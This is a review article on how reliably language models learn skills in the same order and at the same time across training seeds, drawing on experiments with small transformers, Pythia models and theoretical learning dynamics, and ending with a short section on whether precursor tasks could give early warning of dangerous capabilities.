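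This is still a much narrower result than a shared order in pretraining. On bAbI, the 12B runs that followed the recorded sequence averaged about 63,000 tokens each, less than a millionth of the text in an ordinary Pythia run. Five skills also allow few possible orders. And the algorithm responds to the skills furthest behind their targets, which may not be the ones a model would learn last without it.

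The timing transferred less well than the order. Choi and colleagues warn that copying the small model's data shares round by round can fail, because the two models go through the stages at different speeds. It took the three trial rounds to determine where the 12B model was in the sequence.

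## Why do some seeds learn a skill early, others late and others never?

Runs that differ only in seed can learn the same skill at very different points in training, and some small models never learn it. In the best-studied cases, the model has to form a particular attention pattern or adopt one of two competing rules, and chance affects both the timing and the outcome. The overall order in which runs learn many skills can still be stable if the skills differ enough in difficulty.

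### Runs that split into two groups

A skill is bimodal across seeds if runs that differ only in seed split into a group that has it and a group that lacks it. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) looked for such splits by training small transformers on counting and addition, using hundreds of seeds. They described the work in *Distributional Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, which they later expanded and renamed *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

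In the counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. In the addition task, it writes the digits of a sum in reverse order, with labels that show which digits line up. The researchers trained the models on sequences of up to 30 numbers and sums of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 60 numbers and 40 digits. They trained 250 models of each size on counting and 200 on addition.

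At many model sizes, the addition models split into one group that mostly succeeded on the longer sums and another that mostly failed. Counting was easier, but about a quarter of the two-layer runs still failed. Good results on the training lengths don't guarantee success on longer ones. Single-layer counting models were nearly perfect on sequences of 30, but all of them failed on sequences of 60.

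The smallest models trained on addition all failed too. Successful runs appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads, which Zhao and colleagues regard as the minimum capacity for the task. Beyond that point, the share of successful runs grew gradually with model size.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

Most studies train only one model of each size, which can make this gradual growth look like a sudden jump. In the following invented example, a successful run always scores 90% and a failed run always scores 0%:

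| Model size | Chance of success | Most likely score of one run | Average score of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 0% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 20% | 0% | 18% |
| 3 | 40% | 0% | 36% |
| 4 | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| 6 (largest) | 95% | 90% | 85.5% |

The most likely score jumps from 0% to 90% between sizes 3 and 4, although the chance of success rises by only 20 percentage points. A researcher who trains one model of each size has a 55% chance of seeing a single clean jump somewhere, but only a 21% chance of seeing it between sizes 3 and 4. In nearly all the cases without a single clean jump, a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded.

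Zhao and colleagues found both sudden and steady improvement in their counting runs. They grouped the runs by seed number and scored each series with two measures:

breakthroughness = R / √(median of d²),

linearity = R / √(mean of d²),

where the d are the changes in score from each size to the next. R is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, with a minus sign if the lowest score comes at the larger size. A steady rise from 2% to 92% over five sizes scores 4 on both measures. If the scores are instead 2%, 4%, 5%, 90% and 92%, breakthroughness is 45 and linearity is 2.1. The series for seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness, and the series for seed 205 had the highest linearity. The seed numbers have no significance of their own, because the same number produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

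Making a model larger can make it less likely to succeed. When the researchers widened four-layer counting models, average accuracy first fell and then rose again. The successful runs kept improving as width increased, so the average fell because fewer runs succeeded. With only one run per size, larger models could have appeared unable to learn the skill.

If half of the runs at a given model size learn a skill, that skill has no single place in the acquisition order for that size. It ties for last in the runs that never learn it and may come much earlier in the others.

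### Does the scoring create the split?

The counting and addition tests use exact-match scoring, which can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a continuous measure of error,

error = average over test sequences of the largest loss on any one token.

They used the largest loss because an average over the sequence can hide a serious mistake. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99 in nine places and 0.01 in the tenth, its average loss is only 0.47, but its largest loss is 4.6.

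The addition models still split into two groups at the sizes where their accuracy had split. The counting models' two groups were less distinct because their failed runs were more spread out. Exact-match scoring therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for addition.

### Multiple-choice questions

Zhao and colleagues tested whether larger language models also split into groups, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. They randomly reinitialized the last attention layer and the output layer, then trained the whole model further on a mix of news text and practice questions for the knowledge test MMLU. They repeated this with different random weights and different shares of practice questions. The revised paper reports 80 reinitializations per setting, but its appendix gives 20 for the 1.5B results.

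The models again formed groups, this time by how well they did on MMLU. Loss on the test questions even separated groups of weak models that had similar accuracy, especially when only 5% of the training data was practice questions. By contrast, the distribution of training loss across the 80 runs had a single smooth peak, so the groups didn't arise simply because some runs trained badly overall.

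Reinitializing the last layers only approximates independent pretraining. All the runs started with the same earlier layers, which already contained most of what Qwen2.5 had learned. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the sudden improvement on MMLU comes from learning to give answers in the required format, which is a narrower skill than knowing the answers. Models pretrained separately could differ more, because their earlier layers would differ too, or less, because a full pretraining run would give slower runs more time to catch up. The experiment shows that chance can split runs of a practical language model into distinct groups, but not how often this happens in ordinary pretraining.

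### Runs that settle on different grammatical rules

Sometimes a run that fails to learn one rule has learned another. To turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into a question, English moves the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front: "Will the dog that can swim bark?" A model that moves the first auxiliary instead would produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" The correct rule is called hierarchical because it depends on sentence structure, and the incorrect one is called linear because it depends only on word order.

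In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small transformers on questions that fit both rules, then tested them on questions where the rules give different answers. A model scores 100% on this test if it follows the hierarchical rule and 0% if it follows the linear rule. They also trained the models to copy statements. Some of these contained a center-embedded clause, such as "that can swim" in the example, which separates the subject from its verb.

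The researchers used the same 50 seeds with each dataset. All the models were perfect on new questions that fit both rules. When the data had no center-embedded statements, none of the 50 learned the hierarchical rule. When all the statements were center-embedded, the models strongly favored it. With a mixture of statements, some runs settled on one rule, some settled on the other, and some kept switching. Qin and colleagues measured the switching by total variation,

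TV = (1/n) Σ |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|,

where aₜ is the accuracy at checkpoint t, n is the number of checkpoints, and the checkpoints are 2,000 steps apart. A run that alternates between 20% and 80% has a total variation of about 0.6. A run that rises once from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints has a total variation of less than 0.01.

The runs with low total variation always finished near 0% or 100%, while the other, unstable runs could finish anywhere in between. The runs therefore split clearly into two groups only if the unstable ones are left out. Whether an unstable run has "learned" the rule depends on when training stops.

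With the original version of the training data, every run learned the linear rule first. The models scored 0% on the test at about the time their training loss leveled off, and some of them began to use the hierarchical rule only later. The runs differed in when this change happened, whether it happened at all, and whether it lasted.

How much the seed matters also depends on the data. When the center-embedded statements used fewer than five sentence structures, the models memorized those structures and training was stable. With five to 20 structures, many runs were unstable. With at least 50, the runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule.

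Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 80 seeds per setting, twice as many training steps and models of different depths. When 10% of the statements favored the hierarchical rule, some runs scored 0% and others 80% to 100%. The split was statistically significant under Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a distribution is from having a single peak. Some runs still learned the linear rule when all the statements favored the hierarchical one, perhaps because the statements weren't varied enough.

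When 90% of the statements favored the hierarchical rule, three-layer models clustered around 70% accuracy, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. With a threshold of 50% accuracy, most three-layer models would count as having learned the rule, even though they applied it inconsistently, and some six-layer models would count as never having learned it. These models had tiny vocabularies (72 words in Qin and colleagues' experiments) and were trained on artificial sentences, so their failure rate is weak evidence of how often models trained on ordinary text would fail.

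### When ten Pythia seeds learn to copy

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for similar variation in models trained on ordinary text. They used the ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes and tested four skills, with one question for each:

- **Copying:** after a string of numbers and most of a second copy, the model gives the last number.
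- **In-context repetition:** after "atten" in a text that has already contained "attention", the model gives "tion".
- **Pattern completion:** the model continues a numbered list.
- **Indirect object identification:** in a sentence where John gives something to Mary, the model names Mary as the recipient.

The researchers counted a skill as learned if the correct token was the model's most probable answer at the final checkpoint. For each learned skill, they used binary search to find when this first happened. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of the run, then searched the earlier half if the answer was right or the later half if it was wrong. By repeating this, they could find the change among the 154 checkpoints with about eight tests. They set the acquisition time at the midpoint between the last wrong checkpoint and the first right one, so a model that was wrong at step 20,000 and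 right at step 21,000 had an acquisition time of step 20,500.

Binary search works only if a model that starts to give the right answer keeps giving it. Otherwise, the search could find a later success instead of the first, and a skill gained and lost before the end would count as never learned. Baherwani and colleagues report that their models kept giving the right answer. This check is worth repeating when the method is extended to other tasks, because the smallest Pythia models get worse on some benchmarks late in training.

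Models learned to answer the copying question at widely varying points in training, even when they were the same size. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never did. All ten models at 160M and all ten at 410M succeeded, but with only ten models per size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 31%. In-context repetition appeared fairly early even in small models. Indirect object identification was much less reliable, and at around 124M parameters it was often missing in most seeds.

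Baherwani and colleagues attribute the variation to the starting weights, but changing the seed in PolyPythias also changes the data order. The six 160M runs that vary only one of these at a time could show which matters more. Differences in overall training success probably don't explain the variation. *Why Language Model Capabilities Emerge Randomly* (2026), an accompanying article, notes that Pythia models of the same size reach similar training loss but differ in which of these skills they learn.

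In one 410M run, the probability of the correct number stayed near zero for most of training, then rose to about 0.6 between neighboring checkpoints. Because probability is continuous, a pass mark can't have created this jump. But the checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, so a rise spread over several hundred steps would look just as sudden.

### Moving a skill to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside the model. An attention head computes its output as

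output = SV,

where V contains information from each token and S gives the weight that the head places on each token. They took the last checkpoint before a model could answer the question and the first checkpoint after. They ran the question through the later model, recorded the attention weights S′ of one head, and used them in place of S in the earlier model, so that the head's output became S′V. V and the rest of the earlier model kept their own weights. This technique is a form of activation patching.

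They did this for every head and selected the 16 that raised the probability of the correct answer most. They excluded heads that had only shifted more attention to the first token, which is common among attention heads and hard to interpret. Patching the selected heads together recovered most of the later model's improvement. Patching more heads helped more, so the skill didn't depend on any single head.

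For the copying question, one important head attended to the previous token and another to the matching place in the first copy of the string. So the earlier model could already use the right information once its attention was directed there. For indirect objects, one head at first gave much of its attention to "John" and later gave most of it to "Mary".

This is good evidence that attention was holding the skill back at that moment. However, the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same question they used to measure the improvement, so some of the improvement may be specific to that question. Testing the heads on new questions would show how much. The patch also moved the skill forward by only one checkpoint, and it might do nothing 20,000 steps earlier, when the rest of the model was less developed.

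Patching also doesn't explain why one run learns to copy much later than another. Trott found that previous-token heads form around step 1,000 in every Pythia seed studied. If a run learns to copy long after that, the delay probably comes from another part of the mechanism, such as the head that finds the matching place.

### Equally hard skills in different orders

To study attention under simpler conditions, Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers to compute 16 output bits from 16 random input bits. Each output depended on three of the inputs and was 1 if an odd number of them were 1. In matrix form, the task is

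y = Ax mod 2,

where x is the input, y is the output, and A is a 16 × 16 matrix with three 1s in each row. To predict an output bit, the model has to discover which three inputs matter, so learning to predict it amounts to learning one row of the matrix.

The model's loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly, and each drop came when the model learned a row. In one case, between steps 2,500 and 3,000, two attention heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to picking out the right inputs. Models with different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

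Every row has three 1s, so no row should be much harder than another, and a shared order is least likely here. Baherwani and colleagues don't give a rank correlation for the rows, and they describe drawing a new matrix for each training run. If the seeds they compared had different matrices, some of the variation in order would come from differences in the task. Training many seeds on one fixed matrix would show how much the order varies when the task stays the same.

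Finding the right inputs was the hard part. When the researchers added a multiple of A to the attention scores, which pointed every head toward the right inputs, the model learned the task almost at once, without long plateaus. The task was also hardest when each output depended on about half of the inputs, which is when the number of possible patterns is largest. For example, there are 560 ways to choose three inputs out of 16, but 12,870 ways to choose eight. Both results suggest that training works like a search through possible attention patterns.

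More attention heads made this search faster, even when the heads were smaller and the total width stayed the same. The article compares heads to lottery tickets, because each one might be the head that finds the right pattern. The simplest version of this idea can explain early, late and missing skills together. Suppose that each head has the same small chance of finding the pattern at every step. If one head would need τ steps on average, a model with H heads needs τ/H steps on average, and the chance that it has found nothing after T steps is

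P(not learned by step T) = e^(−HT/τ).

If the average wait is 70,000 steps, 10% of runs learn the skill within about 7,400 steps, half within about 48,500, and 13% still lack it at the end of a Pythia run. Doubling the number of heads lowers that share to about 2%. Under this formula, runs fail to learn the skill only because they stop too soon. Real training is more complicated because the learning rate falls, heads influence one another, and a skill may need several patterns. In the grammar experiments, the search also ended in some runs because they had settled on another rule.

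Changing what a model learns first can shorten some of these waits. Baherwani and colleagues trained 160M models on artificial sequences and then on web text for 5,000 steps, using four seeds and testing the skills every ten steps. The models learned in-context repetition earlier than models trained only on web text, but didn't consistently learn pattern completion earlier. None of them learned to copy within the 5,000 steps. This is weak evidence about any single skill, because there were only four seeds and they varied so much, but it suggests that early training can speed up one skill more than another and so might change their order.

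### One question or many?

A single question is an unreliable test of a skill. Baherwani and colleagues chose single questions because models learned to answer different questions about the same skill at different times, which made it hard to identify the important heads. They suggest that a model may learn how to copy in one step but separately learn when to copy. The variation between seeds therefore reflects both when runs learn to copy and when they solve the particular string being tested.

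Averaging acquisition times over many questions would separate variation in the timing of copying itself from variation due to the choice of string. Suppose that the acquisition times for one question have a standard deviation of 20,000 steps across seeds. If half of the variance is specific to the question, an average over 100 questions would still have a standard deviation of about 14,000 steps, which would mean that the timing of copying itself varies a lot. If 90% of the variance is specific to the question, the standard deviation would fall to about 6,600 steps, which would mean that most of the scatter comes from the choice of string.

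The paper includes a check with more than one copying question, but it addresses a different issue. For 410M models that could answer all the questions, the researchers selected the 16 most important heads for each question and counted how many were shared. On average, about six of the 16 were shared, compared with one or two expected by chance. The overlap ranged from ten heads in the original run to two in seed 9, which is barely above chance. The counts in every run are consistent with comparing only two questions.

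The check supports the idea that most runs use some of the same machinery for different strings, but it doesn't show that ranking the runs from earliest to latest would give the same order with another string. It includes only seven of the ten 410M seeds, because a seed had to succeed on every copying question. All ten had succeeded on the original question, so the other three must have failed at least one of the other questions. The finding that every 410M run learns to copy therefore depends on which question is used.

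### How unstable timing fits with a stable order

These results seem to conflict with findings of consistency, but individual skills can change position even when the correlation across many skills is high. Liu and colleagues found a mean rank correlation of 0.81 between models across a large set of tasks. Van der Wal and colleagues concluded from earlier work that core semantic functions emerge at a consistent stage of training, whatever the model size or seed.

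Suppose that each skill has a typical acquisition time and that each run departs from it at random. On a logarithmic scale, if both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the correlation between two runs is

r = B / (B + W),

where B is the variance between the typical times of different skills and W is the variance between runs for the same skill. A rho of 0.81 corresponds to an r of about 0.82, so W is about 22% of B. If about two-thirds of the skills have typical times within a factor of 3.2 of the middle one, then about two-thirds of runs learn a given skill within a factor of 1.7 of its typical time. A skill that typically appears at step 20,000 would appear anywhere from step 12,000 to step 34,000 in most runs, and outside that range in the rest.

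The chance that two skills swap places then depends on how far apart their typical learning times are. If those times are 2,000 and 20,000 steps, a run would learn the skills in the usual order 99.9% of the time. At 20,000 and 30,000 steps, that falls to about 70%, and two runs would agree with each other only 58% of the time. The ranking as a whole looks stable because most pairs of skills in a varied set are far apart.

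Two other differences between the studies help explain the contrast. Liu and colleagues scored most tasks on many questions, which averages out the noise from individual questions. They also left out Pythia models below 410M parameters, which most often fail completely at copying. But because they didn't repeat training runs with different seeds, they couldn't measure how much the timing of any one task varies between seeds.

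### Comparing skills within each run

The scatter in acquisition times doesn't reveal how often two skills swap places, because some runs may simply be slow at everything. Consider an invented example with four runs, in which skill B takes the same four acquisition times in both cases:

| Run | Skill A learned | Skill B learned, case 1 | Skill B learned, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Step 10,000 | Step 15,000 | Step 45,000 |
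| 2 | Step 20,000 | Step 25,000 | Step 35,000 |
| 3 | Step 30,000 | Step 35,000 | Step 25,000 |
| 4 | Step 40,000 | Step 45,000 | Step 15,000 |

A chart of acquisition times for each skill would look identical in the two cases, but A comes before B in every run of case 1 and in only two of the four runs of case 2. The order in case 1 is stable even though the timing varies by a factor of four.

The direct test is therefore to compare pairs of skills within each seed and count how often each is learned first. A first version would need no new training, because Baherwani and colleagues have already measured four skills in the same 50 runs, which gives six pairs at each model size. If both skills in a pair were equally likely to come first, all ten seeds of one size would show the same order only 0.2% of the time. Each skill would have to be tested with many questions, so that a single easy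 or hard string didn't decide the result.

Runs that never learn a skill should stay in the count. If a run learns skill A but not skill B, A came first. A run that learns neither gives no information about their order. Ten seeds are enough to detect frequent reversals but not rare ones. If A came first in all ten, the true rate of reversals could be as high as about 31%.

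## What could make the order the same, and what could make it vary?

Runs probably share much of their learning order because they train on similar text, in which some patterns are far stronger and more common than others. The order varies most among skills that are about equally easy to learn, and chance has the most influence on skills that bring no reward until the model has learned the whole solution. Some skills also depend on others, but a shared order isn't enough to show this without experiments that change the training data.

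These explanations can all be true at once, but they make different predictions:

| Explanation | New seed | Larger model | New training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal strength: models learn the strongest patterns first | Only patterns of similar strength swap places | Same order, continuing to weaker patterns | The order changes if relative strengths change |
| Frequency: models learn the most used skills first | Same order | Same order, continuing to rarer skills | The order changes if relative frequencies change |
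| Dependency: some skills need others first | No skill comes before one that it needs | No skill comes before one that it needs | Removing one skill's data delays the skills that need it |
| Search difficulty: a partial solution brings no reward | Timing varies widely, and equally hard skills swap places | Models learn earlier and fail less often | Examples that reveal part of the solution speed up learning |

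### Stronger patterns first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated how long a simple linear network takes to learn each pattern in its data. The network only multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by another. A singular value decomposition splits the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. A pattern is strong if certain inputs and outputs occur together consistently and in many examples.

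For suitable starting weights, the network learns each pattern independently. Let a and b be the weights that carry one pattern through the two layers, so that the network currently represents the pattern with strength u = ab. Training reduces the squared error (s − ab)², which gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab), τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where t is training time and τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, these equations combine into

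τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because it is proportional to u, which starts near zero. It then speeds up, and it stops when u reaches s. Integrating from the starting value u₀ to s/2 gives the time at which the network has half learned the pattern:

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

The training data determines s. The seed determines u₀, which appears only inside the logarithm, so even large differences in u₀ have a modest effect. These are some values for τ = 1:

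| Strength s | Starting value u₀ | Time to half learn the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 2.48 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 3.18 |
| 1.1 | 0.0001 | 4.23 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 3.45 |

If every pattern starts at 0.001, the network learns them from strongest to weakest. If the pattern of strength 2 starts ten times lower, the network learns it later, but still well before the pattern of strength 1. It would have to start about 500 times lower to be learned second. For a pattern of strength 1.1, starting ten times lower is enough for the network to learn the pattern of strength 1 first. A new seed can therefore easily change the order of patterns with similar strengths, but will rarely change the order of patterns with very different strengths.

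The formula also shows how runs can learn skills in the same order but at different times. Halving the learning rate doubles τ, which doubles all the times in the table and leaves the order unchanged.

A linear network with N units in its middle layer can learn only N patterns, and training settles on the N strongest. A small network should therefore learn the same patterns in the same order as a large one, but stop sooner. Every seed should also end up with the same patterns, so this theory can't explain why some runs never learn a skill that others do.

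Saxe and colleagues found that the formula was a good approximation for linear networks with small random starting weights. A nonlinear network learned the same data in a similar way, though they warn that this probably depends on the task. The formula assumes that the input features are uncorrelated, but words in a text are correlated.

### When the starting weights matter more

Chance can matter much more in networks with attention. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, studied networks whose loss falls in stages separated by plateaus. During each plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. The network leaves the plateau by starting to use another unit, such as a neuron or an attention head, and may then reach a new saddle point.

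In linear networks, this happens in stages because the patterns have different strengths. In linear self-attention, a simplified form of attention, it happens because the heads have different starting weights. The simplest equation with this behavior is

dv/dt = v², which gives v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t).

The larger a head's weight v is, the faster it grows relative to its size. If two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the larger one reaches 1 at t = 999, when the other is still at about 0.009, so the lead has grown from 11% to more than a hundredfold. If both had grown exponentially at the same rate, the lead would still be 11%. Halving the starting value also roughly doubles the wait, a much larger effect on timing than in the linear network.

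Simulations by Zhang and colleagues agreed with this analysis. Adding heads shortened the plateaus in linear self-attention, while adding neurons to a linear network made little difference. Making all the patterns equally strong removed every plateau except the first in the linear network, but only shortened the plateaus in the attention model.

The order of skills could still be the same across seeds, because chance may determine which head grows first while the data determines which pattern that head learns. In the small Pythia models that Trott studied, for example, heads that attend to the previous token formed at about the same time but in different layers. The mathematical analysis of growth covers only two-layer networks with small starting weights, so it may not apply to full language models.

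### Common skills first

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, called quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. They rank the quanta from most to least used and assume that the probability of needing the k-th one for a randomly chosen prediction is

pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive number and ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the training time for each quantum is proportional to 1/pₖ, and the most common one takes T steps, then the k-th takes

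T × k^(α+1) steps.

With α = 0.4, the second quantum takes 2.6 times as long to learn as the first, but the 101st takes only 1.4% longer than the 100th. Small random differences between runs would therefore reorder the rare skills much more than the common ones. This fits Chang and colleagues' finding that the learning curves of late-learned tokens differ more between runs.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea by training small networks on 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed this formula. Each task was to determine whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd number of 1s. The networks learned the tasks roughly from most to least common. The researchers got less regular results when they varied network size, and they suspect that the starting weights influenced which tasks each network learned.

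Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, found a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time across 64 similar tasks of equal complexity. By the usual conversion, ranking the tasks by frequency would put about 80% of pairs in the order they were learned. Frequency didn't fully determine the order, even though the experiment was designed to make it the main difference between tasks.

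Frequency explains most of the variation in when language models learn words, but the other evidence from language models is less direct. Michaud and colleagues grouped 10,000 tokens by whether a small Pythia model seemed to predict them in the same way. If these groups correspond to quanta, a log-log plot of their size against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is consistent with the theory, but the test did not measure when the model learned each group. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with training steps, which suggests that models learn rare skills sooner than the formula predicts.

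If frequency determines the order, new training data should change the order, but the change in frequencies may have to be large. Suppose one skill is ten times as common as another. A new dataset that halves the frequency of the first and doubles the frequency of the second still leaves the first 2.5 times as common. This could explain why Crystal, whose training data contains much more code, learned tasks in nearly the same order as other models of its size. Similar orders across different developers' models are consistent with the frequency explanation, but are a weak test of it.

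### Skills that need other skills

The basic quantization model treats skills as independent, although Michaud and colleagues suggest that a hierarchy might be more realistic. If every run learns skill A before skill B, B may depend on A, or B may just be harder. To separate these possibilities, researchers can train one model on data for both skills and another on data for B alone. Removing the data for A should delay B if B depends on A, but not if A is merely easier.

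Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) use this idea to define a prerequisite in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models*. They count skill A as a prerequisite of skill B if a model needs no more data to learn B from an equal mixture of both than from data for B alone. Half of the mixture is data for A, so training on A has to help enough to make up for the smaller share of data for B.

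In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 125 million parameters to follow chains of statements, such as "r is 1, y is not r, b is not y". The model learned to find the third value in a chain in 35.9% fewer steps when it was also trained to find the first and second. Only a third of the examples in that mix were about the third value, so the model needed about 21% as many of them as it did when trained on the third value alone. The benefit was smaller in a test with ordinary language, where the task was to write questions in Spanish. Replacing three quarters of the training data for that task with data from related tasks in English and Spanish lowered the final loss by 4.1%.

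However, a skill can help without being necessary. The same researchers found that a model learned the ones digit of a sum in 32% fewer steps when it also practiced the tens digit, which it doesn't need for that calculation. Perhaps the model uses some of the same machinery to compute both digits. When Chen and colleagues divided a set of instructions by type, 97.4% of the possible links between types counted as prerequisites. If nearly every skill helps every other, these links can't determine an order. A useful control would replace the supposed prerequisite with an unrelated skill of equal difficulty, to check whether the benefit is specific to the prerequisite. The models in these experiments had also been pretrained, so the results don't show what a new model has to learn first.

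*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports a much larger effect in small networks trained to determine whether 16 particular bits out of 64 contained an odd number of 1s. When the training data also included four easier tasks, each using four of the 16 bits, 27 of 40 seeds learned the full task. Without the easier tasks, none of the 40 did, even after 2 billion examples. The easier tasks probably help because there are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits out of 64, compared with about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

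Even here, combining the parts is only a partial explanation. Networks with a single hidden layer can't compute the four parts in one layer and combine them in the next, yet 19 of 40 seeds still learned the full task. The easier tasks must therefore also help in some other way, perhaps by making it easier for the network to find which bits matter. The seed still mattered too, since 13 of the 40 deeper networks failed to learn the full task despite training on all the parts.

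Minniti and colleagues combine frequency and dependency in one rule:

learning time ∝ conditional complexity / demand.

Demand is the share of examples that require a skill. Conditional complexity is how hard the skill is to learn given what the model has already learned. For example, x⁸ may be much easier for a network to learn once it can square a number, because squaring x three times in a row gives x⁸.

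They tested this rule with pairs of tasks in which the answer to a "child" task combined the answer to its "parent" with some new information. When questions about the child were 1.1 times as common as questions about the parent, the networks learned the parents first. On the same tasks, when child questions were five times as common, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parents.

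This may explain some cases in which Liu and colleagues found that models learned a composite task before its parts. For instance, writing words in capitals may be more common in web text than capitalizing single letters on request. Minniti and colleagues haven't tested their rule on natural language, and the parent and child experiment used only three seeds.

### Searching without partial credit

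Odd-or-even tasks like these are hard to learn because a partial solution doesn't improve the network's loss. If the answer depends on three bits and the network has found two of them, the third is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the network guesses correctly only half the time. A model that is learning to translate, by contrast, lowers its loss a little with each new word it learns.

Barak and colleagues (2022) trained several kinds of networks on this problem in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. The networks made no visible progress for a long time and then learned it abruptly. For small problems with n bits, where only k matter, the number of steps needed to learn was about n raised to a power proportional to k. Finding three relevant bits among 1,000 would therefore take far longer than finding three among 16.

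Barak and colleagues show mathematically that training gradually strengthens the correct solution long before the loss starts to fall, so this is not random guessing, even though it looks like it. If each step had the same small chance of success, the standard deviation of the waiting times across seeds would be as large as their average. If progress is steady but hidden, the waiting times should be more similar, with the remaining differences coming partly from the starting weights. Comparing the standard deviation with the average over many seeds, for a skill such as copying, would help show which description fits language models better. Ten seeds per model size would give only a rough answer, and runs that never learn the skill would have to be counted as waits longer than the run.

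### Image classifiers that share an order

Similar results from image recognition suggest that a shared order isn't specific to language. In *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019), Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall trained many networks on the same images with different seeds. They scored each image by the share of networks that classified it correctly after each pass through the training data, averaged over all passes, so images that the networks learned early have high scores.

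The scores from two groups of 13 ResNet-50 networks had a correlation of 0.99. Averaging over 13 networks removes most of the random variation, so the correlation between two single networks would be lower, about 0.9 if the networks' individual differences are independent. The score also combines when networks learn an image with whether they learn it at all, so images that every network fails on raise the correlation.

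Networks of different designs agreed too. ResNet-50 had a correlation of 0.97 with DenseNet and 0.87 with the much weaker AlexNet. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could classify, then others, as the explanations based on signal strength and frequency predict.

When the researchers gave each image a random label, the networks could still memorize the labels, but no longer in a shared order. The images hadn't changed, so their appearance alone can't have produced the shared order. Random labels have no consistent relationship to the images, so few patterns are much stronger than the rest. According to the formula for linear networks, the seed should then have more influence.

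The order depends on the learning method as well as the data. Hacohen and colleagues also tested AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers. On one set of images, its learning order had a correlation of only 0.35 with that of neural networks. Neural networks may therefore learn in similar orders partly because they all learn by making small changes to their weights that reduce the loss.

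### Evidence that separates the explanations

High agreement between seeds doesn't by itself show which explanation is right, because signal strength, frequency and dependencies between skills would each produce it. Cases where the order varies with the seed are more informative. When Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to find equally sparse attention patterns, models trained from different seeds found them in different orders. We would expect this if models share an order only when skills differ in strength, frequency or difficulty. It also counts against the idea that the training method imposes an order of its own.

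Larger Pythia models usually learned to copy earlier than smaller ones, and their seeds failed less often. The simplest versions of the signal strength and frequency explanations don't account for the earlier learning, because in them a larger model learns more skills but none of them sooner. Both results fit the idea that learning to copy involves a search, which extra attention heads speed up.

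Small language models also don't seem to simply learn the first part of a large model's sequence. If they did, the orders of small and large models would agree more than they do at the 80% threshold. Small models probably fail some tasks that large models learn early, perhaps because those tasks need a mechanism that small models never form.

Runs that never learn a skill could also help to identify dependencies. If skill B needs skill A, a run that never learns A should never learn B, however long it trains. But if B is only rarer or harder than A, some runs may learn B without A. Researchers could test this on the PolyPythias models, using skills such as copying that some of the smaller runs never learn. A single run that learns B but not A would rule out a strict dependency, if the tests measure both skills reliably. A run that learns neither would be weaker evidence for a dependency,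 because a generally poor run may fail at both.

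## Is the order stable enough to give early warning of a dangerous capability?

The order isn't stable enough for a single precursor task to give reliable warning of a dangerous capability. Success on several easier tasks could still be a useful sign that a model needs closer testing. No public study seems to have followed a precursor and a dangerous capability through repeated training runs, so most of the evidence comes from much simpler skills.

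A precursor task can give early warning of a dangerous capability if it meets three conditions. First, in nearly every run, the model must pass the task before it gains the capability. Second, the time between the two must exceed the interval between tests by enough for the developer to respond. Third, the first two conditions must hold for a new model, which may be larger than any whose learning order researchers have studied.

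### Precursors in safety frameworks

AI developers' safety frameworks mostly deal with the dangerous capabilities themselves. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes the usual design, in which a developer names "tripwire capabilities" in advance and commits to a response, such as stricter security or a halt to deployment, if a model shows one. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) suggests six candidates. In mid-2025, only xAI's framework named the tests it would use, but xAI had not decided which scores would trigger a response.

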